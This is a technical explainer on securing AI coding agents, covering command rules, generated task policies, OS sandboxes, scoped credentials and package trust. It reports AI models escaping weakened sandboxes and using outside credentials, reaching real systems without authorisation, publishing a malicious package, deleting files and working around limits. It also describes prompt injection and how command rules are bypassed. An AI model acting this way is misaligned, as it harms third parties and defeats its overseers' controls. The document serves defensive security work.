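Once `make` has started, the agent tool usually receives only its output. The command rules don't apply to the programs `make` starts or the files those programs open. Claude Code's deny rule for SSH keys covers its own file tools and common file commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens a key itself. Blocking such a script requires a boundary that the operating system enforces on every child process.

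Rules that match a shell command's arguments are fragile. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict a download program to GitHub addresses. The same request can be written in several ways, and one site can redirect to another, so the command's text doesn't reliably show where the request will go. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program. Microsoft gives a similar warning about automatic terminal approval in VS Code.

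### Allowlists and denylists

A command that nobody thought to list leads to a prompt or a refusal under an allowlist, but runs under a denylist. Denylists are therefore a weak defence against an attacker, since most harmful results can be reached by more than one command and the list has to include them all. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) studies this weakness in denylists for Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. It draws on more than 1,600 denylists from public GitHub projects, so developers evidently use them a lot.

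A short deny list can still be reasonable where the developer has other protection. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* include the instructor's own Claude Code settings, which allow every shell command except about 20 well-known destructive operations, such as formatting a disk. The slides call such deny patterns guardrails against accidents. The instructor accepts the risk because everything important is on a remote server, but warns students not to start with these settings.

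Allowlists are stronger only if their entries are narrow. `git log *` permits one kind of Git command, while `git *` permits all of them, including any that can start another program. Some development tools run whatever command follows their name, so an allow rule for such a tool approves every command it can start. Claude Code won't approve several such tools through a general rule, but its built-in list can't include every one a team might install.

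Narrow allowlists slow work down because developers have to approve each new command. The usual shortcut is to approve a command and choose not to be asked again. Claude Code saves that choice as an allow rule for the whole repository, including in later sessions. Approving a deployment command during an urgent repair may therefore also approve it for an unrelated task months later. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay, meaning that permission appropriate at one point in a workflow becomes excessive as the work changes.

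### Rules set for each task

A fixed rule set has to cover every task the agent might receive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that permissions broad enough for every task will often exceed what any one task requires. The alternative is to write new rules for each task. Developers can already do this in part by starting a session with extra deny rules, but few will write a careful policy before every bug fix, so researchers have tried to generate the rules automatically.

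In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, built at Google. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy. The model reads no emails, web pages or other outside material, so an attacker who controls those can't influence the policy at this stage. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy.

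A Sapien policy can take the agent's earlier steps into account. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then use it to pay anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transaction history first, and then permit a payment only to a sender in that history and only for the amount received.

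To test this, the researchers assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent and checked whether each policy left any route to the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simpler system that generates a list of permitted tools for each task. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, Sapien blocked 93–95% of attacks, depending on the model, and the tool lists blocked 83–87%. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% and the tool lists blocked 32.4%. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use tools that the task itself needed, so tool lists were bound to do badly there.

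Agents under Sapien completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. They also took longer, averaging about 11 minutes per Toolathlon task instead of nine.

These results are encouraging for agents that use narrow tools, but they probably don't carry over to coding agents. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool and required Sapien to specify which terminal commands it permitted. They acknowledge that a tool for running arbitrary code is very hard to constrain through its arguments, and coding agents do much of their work with that kind of tool. Most of the attacks Sapien missed depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote or read. For the payments service, a policy might confine the agent to the refund code, but it couldn't check whether an edit there was correct.

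Generated rules can also be too strict. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions an office task needs. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the agent's excess exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding the task predictions raised this to 84.4%, though the measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed as an improvement. The small model removed needed permissions in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Both exceeded the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use. The tasks were based on the policy of an invented company, so error rates in real use may differ.

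The payments bug shows why such mistakes are hard to avoid. The developer asks only for a fix, and the agent later discovers that it needs a decimal library. A policy written from the request alone would probably forbid installing it. Writing the policy after the agent has read the public issue could allow the installation, but it could also let whoever wrote the issue influence the policy.

*Trident* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people write a fixed outer policy and a library of rule templates in advance. For each task, a model selects templates and can narrow them, but it can't widen them or write new ones. Details that emerge during the work, such as the recipient of a payment, fill blanks in the template. A company could apply this to coding agents by using managed settings as the outer policy. One template might permit a single new library from an approved source, with the library's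 name filled in when the agent needs it.

A team can also find out by experiment which permissions a coding task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the instruction files that repositories supply to agents, which may request more access than the task needs. It removes one permission at a time and runs the same task again in a restricted sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. It detected all 314 malicious files in its evaluation and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. The method requires a trusted test environment and at least two runs of each task, so it is better suited to files that a team will use repeatedly than to files used for a single bug fix.

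### Mistakes, intent and approval

Command rules remain useful because most of an agent's errors involve no attempt to evade the rules. An agent that misjudges a cleanup usually writes the command in its ordinary form, which rules cover well. `git push` is the normal way to delete branches on a shared server, so an ask rule for it would have paused the branch cleanup in Anthropic's incident log.

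A refusal works better when it includes an alternative, since a blocked agent often tries another way to do the same thing. A Codex rule can include a reason, and OpenAI recommends using it to suggest a safer command. The rule can also list examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. These reasons and examples give the team a fairly precise record of what it meant to permit. If the team keeps the file in version control, colleagues can review changes to it like any other code.

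Rules in the agent tool can also use information that stronger controls lack. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task than one close to the file or service, but is easier to get around. A sandbox can stop a command from wiping a disk, but it can't determine whether the user's request justified sending a particular email. An ask rule can put that question to a person, though its value then depends on how carefully the person reads the prompt.

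In the running example, the ask rule for the `ci` folder would show the developer the change to the build workflow while the agent was still working, before the change became a few lines in a large pull request. The rule covers Claude Code's editing tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises. A script that rewrote the workflow wouldn't trigger the prompt, so the company would also need a check when the change enters the shared repository.

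## Sandboxes and scoped credentials

A sandbox restricts a script while it runs, which a command rule can't do. It limits which files, network addresses and system functions the script can reach, regardless of what command started it or who wrote the text that led the agent to run it.

### How the operating system confines a process

To open a file or contact a server, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the program is running in a sandbox, the kernel checks each request against the sandbox's rules and returns an error for anything they forbid. Child processes inherit the rules and can't remove them. When `make test` starts Python and Python loads the decimal library, the library's code runs under the same limits as `make`.

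The check has to run somewhere the agent can't alter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with its user's files and accounts. In all four, the code that controlled file access had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Operating systems normally separate these so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but the principle applies to them too.

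Most sandboxes for coding agents use a few features that macOS and Linux already provide:

| Feature | System | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | A profile of permitted operations, such as reading or writing particular files and using the network |
| Landlock | Linux | Which folders a process can read or write, which TCP ports (numbered network channels) it can use, and some contact with other processes |
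| seccomp | Linux | Which system calls a process can make |
| Namespaces | Linux | Which folders, network connections and other processes exist from the process's point of view |

Linux sandboxes usually combine several features because each has gaps. A seccomp filter can block the system call that mounts a disk, but it can't block access to particular files, because the call that opens a file contains only a pointer to the file's name in memory. Landlock can restrict file access but not most other system calls. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a tool that sets up namespaces, and Codex adds a seccomp filter.

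The kernel can't enforce network rules alone, because people write them with domain names and the kernel handles numeric addresses. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks all network access except through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards a connection only if the requested domain is on an approved list. According to Anthropic, the built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends and relies on the domain name the program supplies. Hostile code may therefore be able to disguise where a connection goes. An organisation can use its own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic if it also configures programs in the sandbox to trust that proxy's certificate.

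Containers use namespaces and related features to give a group of programs its own files and network, but those programs still share the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the host. gVisor, an open-source system, takes an intermediate approach by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host.

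Any of these can fail if the company puts too much inside. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed process with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the whole host. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

### Sandlock and the cost of starting a sandbox

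Agents run many short commands, so a sandbox with a noticeable startup time will slow them down. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox designed for this pattern. It needs no administrator rights or container image.

Sandlock enforces each rule as early as it safely can. If a rule can be settled before the program starts, such as which folders the program may write to, Landlock or seccomp enforces it in the kernel. If a rule depends on what the program does, such as which server it contacts, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection, so a hostile program can't change the address after the check. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule without leaving a gap between the check and the operation, it refuses the operation.

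Sandlock can also hold file changes in a temporary layer, which the developer can inspect and keep or discard. A layer like this might have saved the 48,000 files that an agent deleted through Windows junctions, though Sandlock runs only on Linux.

Wang and Zheng compare typical start-up times:

| Method | Approximate start-up time | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Shared with the host |
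| Bubblewrap or Firejail | 30 ms | Shared with the host |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms | Its own |
| gVisor | 200 ms | A second kernel in front of the host's |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | Shared with the host |

Sandlock itself accounts for about 5 of its 6 milliseconds. In a test, the Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox. Network messages that go through the supervisor have a median round trip of 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the extra time is trivial next to a call to a language model.

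These figures come from one modest workstation. Sandlock passed all ten checks of whether it blocked and allowed the right operations, but the checks didn't include a skilled attacker trying to break out. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine where mutually hostile users share a computer. Still, start-up time is no longer much of a reason to run an agent's commands without a sandbox. Even a container adds its 300-millisecond start-up delay only once if the agent keeps it open for the whole session.

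### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the decimal library is an impostor. If the sandbox limits its file access but not its network access, the library can send out whatever it can still read, which may include the source code and any key the rules missed. If the sandbox limits only network access, the library can change a shell start-up file or another program that later runs outside the sandbox with unrestricted network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore treats the two limits as parts of one control.

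When either the file rules or the network rules are weak, the sandbox relies more on the other. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer but write only to the working folder. Its protection against data theft therefore depends heavily on the network rules, unless someone also blocks commands from reading the places where secrets are stored.

### Claude Code and Codex by default

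The two products' defaults, as their makers documented them in May 2026, differ considerably:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | Working folder | Working folder and temporary folders, except a few protected paths |
| Network access for commands | Asks about each new domain once the sandbox is on | Off, with approval needed for commands that use it |
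| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | Only through Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 | Native sandbox, or Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 |

Codex is safer than Claude Code with default settings. A developer may also think Claude Code's sandbox is on when it isn't, because if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An organisation can change this to a hard failure, and probably should if it relies on the sandbox.

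Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while Claude Code's own file tools follow the permission rules. The two systems share some settings. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the payments team's deny rule for SSH keys to the sandbox's file limits, so the operating system also blocks a Python script that tries to open the keys.

A sandbox also reduces interruptions. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the boundary could run without approval. It argues that this also improves safety, since people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. That is plausible, but the 84% figure doesn't show how many harmful actions people would have caught by reading the prompts that disappeared.

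The team may have wanted some of those prompts. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, Claude Code applies ask rules only to commands that can't run in the sandbox. The payments team has an ask rule for `pip install`. If the developer has already approved the package registry's domain, the installation can run inside the sandbox with no prompt, and the developer loses the chance to notice an odd library name. Deny rules still apply. Claude Code also has a mode that keeps the usual prompts inside the sandbox, but it interrupts the developer more often.

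Both products let a command run outside the sandbox with approval. After a sandbox error, Claude Code may propose running the same command unsandboxed, and an organisation can turn this option off.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex separates installation from the agent's work. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the developer has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts. This suits a project whose libraries are known in advance. In the payments example, the agent finds halfway through that it needs a decimal library, so someone has to add it to the setup or give the agent access to the package registry. Adding it to the setup is still risky, because an impostor package's installation script would run with access to both the network and the secrets.

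### What restrictions cost

A sandbox can also block legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds operating-system restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The restrictions have three axes: where processes can connect (network), where they can write (filesystem) and what administrative powers they have (privilege). The researchers tested three policies:

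- *Control* gives the agent root, the Linux administrator account, with an open network and a writable filesystem.
- *Non-root* gives it an ordinary account that can't regain administrator powers. The network and filesystem stay open.
- *NIST-derived high* also makes the system's files read-only and limits the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use. It removes further privileges too. The name refers to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose security controls inspired it.

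The researchers did not warn the agents about the limits, so the agents encountered them as ordinary system errors. Each of 12 models attempted every task three times under each policy, for a total of 9,612 runs. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. The other four models used an agent tool called Terminus-2.

| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, NIST-derived high | Cost increase, control to high |
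|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
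| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |

Every model succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models don't mean much.

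Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks require something the strictest policy forbids, such as installing a program in a system folder. On the other 82, average success was 72.5% in the control condition, 66.9% under non-root and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Most of the drop therefore came from removing administrator rights, and the file and network limits added little on average. Terminal-Bench tasks often assume root access, which many companies already deny to developers on their laptops. These companies may lose only a few points by adding a sandbox, although the study doesn't measure each type of restriction separately.

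The remaining loss was fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. For the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within the noise. For the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution that obeyed the policy, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could get a similar warning by running its normal build inside the sandbox before letting an agent work there.

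Agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. The share of runs that stopped early was 2.4% under the control policy and 2.7% under the strictest policy, but timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The researchers also ran two tasks 100 times each under both policies with GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, even though the success rate held steady on one. The researchers attributed the higher cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source when the normal installation failed.

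Boundary-Bench measures how much the restrictions hinder agents, not whether they stop attacks. But the workarounds also affect security, because an agent that keeps trying other routes after a refusal will sometimes find one that the administrator left open by mistake.

### When the sandbox has a gap

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

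Merely reaching outside the sandbox is much more common. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and puts something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives the rates for the most serious category, in which a model used what it found without reasonable authorisation. The rates were 25.8% for Mythos 5, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Pogorelec's figures appear to count any use of outside material, which would explain why they fall between these two sets of rates.

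The newer models evidently show more restraint after they get out of the sandbox than before. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because Siren's scenarios are designed to be tempting and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's products include. The tasks also put some pressure on the model, for instance by stressing urgency, but they never included an instruction to leave the sandbox.

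The models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. This suggests an easy improvement on Boundary-Bench's silent errors, which is to tell the agent what the limits are so that it spends less effort working around them. The operating system still has to enforce the limits, since injected text may lead a model to ignore the instruction. Anthropic likewise says that such measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws.

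A sandbox can be misconfigured without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set that the search had missed.

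A network limit needs a test before the agent starts. Before each run, Boundary-Bench tries forbidden operations to confirm that they fail, tries to bypass the limits, and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, it discards that environment and builds another. A company could run a short version of these checks whenever it creates an agent's workspace.

### A separate identity for each agent

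A sandbox can control whether a process can contact GitHub, but GitHub sets the process's permissions according to the credential it receives. An agent that uses the developer's login therefore has the developer's access on GitHub.

Under ISM-2133, each agent's identity should be separate from those of other agents and from staff accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) also added ISM-2134, which recommends a register of agents, and ISM-2135, under which the register should record each agent's identifier, owner, business purpose, identities, accounts, credentials and permissions, and the tools and data it can access. If the refund agent starts deleting branches, the security team can use the register to find its owner and the accounts to disable.

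The wording leaves open whether ten sessions of the same coding tool count as one agent or ten. Registering every session would fill the register with entries that nobody reads. It seems more workable to register one agent for each role, such as fixing bugs in the payments service, and to issue a new credential for each session so that each one is still identifiable in the logs.

ISM-2141 recommends issuing those credentials on demand with short lifetimes, instead of using long-lived static ones. If the impostor library steals an access token that expires after an hour, the attacker can use it for an hour at most, whereas a stolen static key works until someone notices and revokes it. An automated attack can still do a lot in an hour, so a short lifetime doesn't make a broad credential safe. ISM-2143 partly addresses this by recommending that applications don't share credentials with each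 other or across development, testing, staging and production.

Where possible, the credential should stay out of the sandbox. In Goel's experiment, removing the secrets from the agent's environment ended the leaks. An agent still has to submit its work, and the cloud version of Claude Code shows one way to allow this. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works with a Git proxy outside the sandbox. When the agent pushes code, the proxy verifies the credential and checks, for example, that the push goes to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Code inside the sandbox could steal the limited credential but cannot access the token.

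### The intersection of user and task permissions

ISM-2156 recommends giving an agent only the tools, functions and permissions that its purpose requires. ISM-2157 adds that each tool call should be subject to both the user's access controls and a separate authorisation for the agent's task. The agent may do only what both permit:

`P_effective = P_user ∩ P_task`

Here `P_user` is the set of actions the person who started the agent may take, and `P_task` is the set the organisation allows for this task. The symbol ∩ (intersection) selects the actions that appear in both sets. Each permission has to name an action and a target, because "push code" is far broader than "push to the branch `refund-rounding`".

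For the payments bug, the sets might include the following:

| Permission | In P_user | In P_task | Agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download packages from the company's mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to the branch `refund-rounding` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open a pull request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to the main branch | Yes | No | No |
| Change the build workflow | Yes | No | No |
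| Restart the test server | No | Yes | No |

If the issue contains hidden instructions to push code straight to the main branch, the agent may try, but its credential doesn't allow the push, even though the developer's would.

The company's standard permissions for bug fixes include restarting the test server, but this developer isn't allowed to restart it, so the agent can't either. Without the intersection, the developer could get around that restriction by asking the agent to do it, which would be a confused deputy attack from inside the company.

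At step five of the example, the agent finds that it needs to change the build workflow. Someone with the authority to do so can use an approval gate to extend `P_task` to cover that one change. Under the formula, no change to `P_task` can give the agent more permissions than the developer has.

The result depends on how carefully the organisation defines both sets. If `P_task` includes everything, the agent has all the developer's permissions. `P_user` is just as ineffective when no particular person starts the agent. For example, if an agent starts automatically whenever somebody opens an issue and runs under a service account with broad access, `P_user` excludes almost nothing and `P_task` has to provide nearly all of the protection.

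The formula also misses indirect permissions, which the agent gains through what its actions trigger. If the build server tests every pushed branch with credentials that can deploy to production, the agent can in effect deploy too, though deployment appears in neither set. The company has to include whatever the agent's permitted actions can trigger, or limit the credentials on the server that runs unreviewed branches. Separate credentials for testing and production, as ISM-2143 recommends, would prevent this if the test server holds only the testing ones.

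### What still gets through

Even a correct sandbox and a narrow credential permit some harmful actions, because these can look the same as ordinary work.

An approved destination can receive stolen data. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to create this risk, since an attacker can have an account there too. Boundary-Bench's strictest policy allows GitHub and every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where customers can set up their own storage. Wang and Zheng recommend rules that also limit the type of request and the part of the site it goes to. Enforcing these rules on encrypted traffic requires a proxy that can decrypt it. The payments company could avoid some of the risk by letting the agent download packages only from an internal mirror that accepts no uploads.

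An agent can also leak data through valid credentials. Suppose the agent is allowed to push to `refund-rounding` and the repository is public. If it were confused or manipulated, it could publish a customer's details in a test file, and neither the sandbox nor the credential would prevent the push. Keeping customer data out of the workspace is a better defence than trying to detect it in outgoing pushes.

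Code written inside the sandbox can also run outside it when the developer uses the project's files. Suppose the impostor library adds a few lines to the project's tests. The sandbox restricts those lines when the agent runs them, but not when the developer later types `make test` in an ordinary terminal. Editors and Git can also run code from a project folder automatically, which is one reason to protect configuration files even inside the working folder.

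The developer could run the tests in the agent's sandbox too, and copy out only reviewed changes. But the code eventually has to run outside the sandbox. By then the agent's own edits, the library's files and anything copied from the public issue may be in the same folder, and the sandbox has no record of which came from a stranger.

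## Trust graded by where code comes from

A source trust level is a grade that an organisation gives to code or text based on its origin. The organisation uses the level to decide where code may run and what an agent may do after reading the code or text. A sandbox, by contrast, applies the same limits to a reviewed file and to one that a stranger wrote.

The payments company could use three levels, with 2 as the most trusted:

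| Origin | In the payments example | Level | Where the code may run | What the agent may do after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed internal code | The refund code on the main branch | 2 | Anywhere, including production | Everything the task permits |
| Vetted third-party package | A decimal library the company has approved | 1 | The agent's sandbox, and production as part of a reviewed release | Push to its branch and open a pull request, but install nothing new |
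| Unknown repository | A stranger's sample project that reproduces the rounding error | 0 | A disposable sandbox with no network access or credentials | Edit files and run tests, with no network access or credentials |
| Text from strangers | The public issue | 0 | Nowhere | The same as for an unknown repository |
| The agent's new code | The refund fix and its tests | The lowest level of anything the agent has read | The agent's sandbox, until someone reviews it | Whatever that level allows |

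Under ISM-2157, an agent gets only the permissions that both its user and its task allow. Trust levels add a third set to that intersection:

`P_effective = P_user ∩ P_task ∩ P_level`

Java and .NET, two widely used programming platforms, both tried much finer schemes and gave them up, so three levels may be reasonable even for a company with hundreds of libraries and repositories.

### Java and .NET

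The first version of Java trusted all code on the local machine and confined applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded, to a sandbox. Java 1.2 replaced this with a graded system. Each piece of code had a `CodeSource`, a record of where it came from and, optionally, who signed it. A policy file granted each source permissions, such as reading a particular folder.

A running program usually passes through code from several sources, as when an application calls a library and the library calls Java's own file functions. According to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, the program could do only what every source on that chain of calls was permitted to do:

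`P_thread = P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ ... ∩ P_n`

An applet therefore couldn't gain access to files by calling a trusted library that had it, which blocked one kind of confused deputy attack.

The rule was sometimes too strict. An application that isn't allowed to read the system's font files may still need to display text. Java's display code could call `doPrivileged`, which excluded earlier callers from the permission check, leaving only the display code and whatever it called next.

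Few developers used the system. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal to retire it, explains that a developer who only wanted to limit which files a program could read also had to list every other permission the program needed. If a library needed a permission, all the code that called it needed the same permission, unless the library's author had used `doPrivileged` carefully. The easiest solution was to grant every permission. *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (Inside Java, 2021), a post by a member of Oracle's Java team, adds that the permissions a program needed could change with every update to the application or its libraries.

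The system also burdened Java's maintainers. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, count over 1,000 methods that had to check for permission and over 1,200 that had to elevate their own privileges. Even finding the current time required elevated privileges, because Java had to read a time-zone file. Few applications turned the system on, and in Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of those granted all permissions to their code. Java removed the option to turn it on in version 24.

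.NET had a similar scheme, code access security, which ended the same way. Microsoft's *Code-Access Permissions and Security* records that, from .NET Framework 4, programs started from the desktop, including those on a network share, ran with full trust. Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* now warns against using the scheme as a security boundary based on where code came from, and says the company won't patch ways of escaping it.

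Later versions of .NET kept the old code access security interfaces so that existing code would still compile, but some of them no longer did anything. Microsoft's *Code access security APIs obsolete* explains that a component could request a permission check and continue as if it had passed, so .NET 5 began warning developers who used these interfaces.

Foojay's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* objects that, since Java's change, library code runs with all the permissions of its process. This is true, and the sandboxes that Java's developers recommend instead don't separate a library's permissions from the application's. In production, the decimal library will have the same access as the refund code because they share a process.

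For coding agents, it is more practical to assign trust levels to whole folders, processes and agent sessions, which an operating system can keep apart, than to individual functions. Inside Java argues similarly for sandboxes that block an operation regardless of which code attempts it.

### Trusting a project folder

Developers often know who wrote the files in a folder, but an editor has no way to determine this. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) describes a VS Code prompt where developers state whether they trust a folder's authors. They can answer only yes or no, although the post's examples include code from a friend, which may or may not be safe.

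If the user doesn't trust a folder, VS Code turns off features that can run code from the project, such as tasks and debugging. It also disables AI agents, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. Bob, IBM's coding agent, keeps working in an untrusted folder under tighter limits. IBM's *Workspace trust* states that Bob ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to MCP servers configured there, and asks before every tool call. A developer can therefore use Bob to examine a suspicious project, but this lets a model read whatever the project's author wrote.

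Microsoft warns that after a developer trusts a folder in VS Code, MCP servers configured in it can start without a separate prompt. The folder's contents can also change after that single decision, for instance when the developer downloads a contributor's branch. Asking again after each change would be safer but probably wouldn't work for long, since Microsoft acknowledged in 2021 that users already found the prompt too large and too frequent.

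In the payments example, the developer rightly trusts the folder because it holds the company's own code. The public issue reaches the agent through the bug tracker, so the folder's trust setting does not apply to it.

### Packages and invented names

The agent's next risky step is installing the decimal library. The model may suggest a package name it has invented, and attackers look for such names and register them. OWASP advises checking that a suggested package exists, but that doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Its other checks, such as the package's creation date, download count and maintainer history, are more useful.

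*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a security test of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic had failed to isolate from the internet. The model found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package and, believing it was in a simulation, published a malicious package under that name. The package was on the public registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

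Even a one-day minimum age for packages would have protected those systems. OWASP suggests blocking packages below an age threshold and treating any package less than 30 days old with suspicion. The threshold should apply to each release as well as to the package, because otherwise a malicious update to a ten-year-old library would pass. A minimum age also delays security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve an urgent one early.

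Many companies go further and let developers install only from an internal mirror of approved packages. This matches ISM-2029, which recommends restricting third-party libraries to trustworthy sources. If an agent invents a package name, the install then fails, unless someone has added an impostor package with that name to the mirror. The mirror's owners have to respond quickly to requests, though, or developers will look for a way around it.

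Two more controls are meant to ensure that the package that arrives is the approved one. ISM-2027 recommends verifying software components before importing them, using either a digital signature or a secure hash delivered over a secure channel. The channel must be secure because an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash can make them match. ISM-2154, which the Australian Signals Directorate added in September 2026, recommends pinning dependencies to approved versions in the source code. Pinning protects only if the tool checks that the code it receives matches the pinned version.

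Pinning also preserves the agent's mistakes, so if the agent chose an impostor package, everyone on the team will get it too. Models tend to suggest versions that were current when they were trained, some of which now have known flaws. OWASP therefore recommends choosing versions through the company's normal update process, not from the agent's suggestions.

Package managers usually have an option to disable installation scripts. Disabling them is especially valuable in the setup phase of Codex's cloud version, because a library's code then first runs when the tests load it, after Codex has removed the secrets. Some libraries need a script to build their compiled parts, so the company would have to make exceptions or build those libraries itself.

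### Provenance and its limits

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of software came from and how it was built. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a build record as a list of the components used, the commands run, relevant details of the environment and the files produced. If the build service signs the record, a company can check that the decimal library was built from the source code its maintainers publish.

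This catches an attacker who steals a maintainer's password and uploads a file built somewhere else. It doesn't catch malicious code in the public source, because the build service will build that code as usual and sign an accurate record of the build. Someone who publishes an impostor library can therefore supply valid provenance for it. ISM-2055 recommends using these records where they exist, but the directorate cautions that a build record alone doesn't show that the source, the build process or the resulting files are trustworthy.

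Even a company's own name on a package is weak evidence that the package is safe. Trent describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a developer's AI coding session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. Self-spreading malware then reached about 100 internal repositories and poisoned a package the company published. A scheme that gave level 2 to everything from inside the company would have given it to the infected code too. The table therefore gives level 2 only to reviewed code, though malware that can write to a repository may be able to skip the review unless the repository enforces it.

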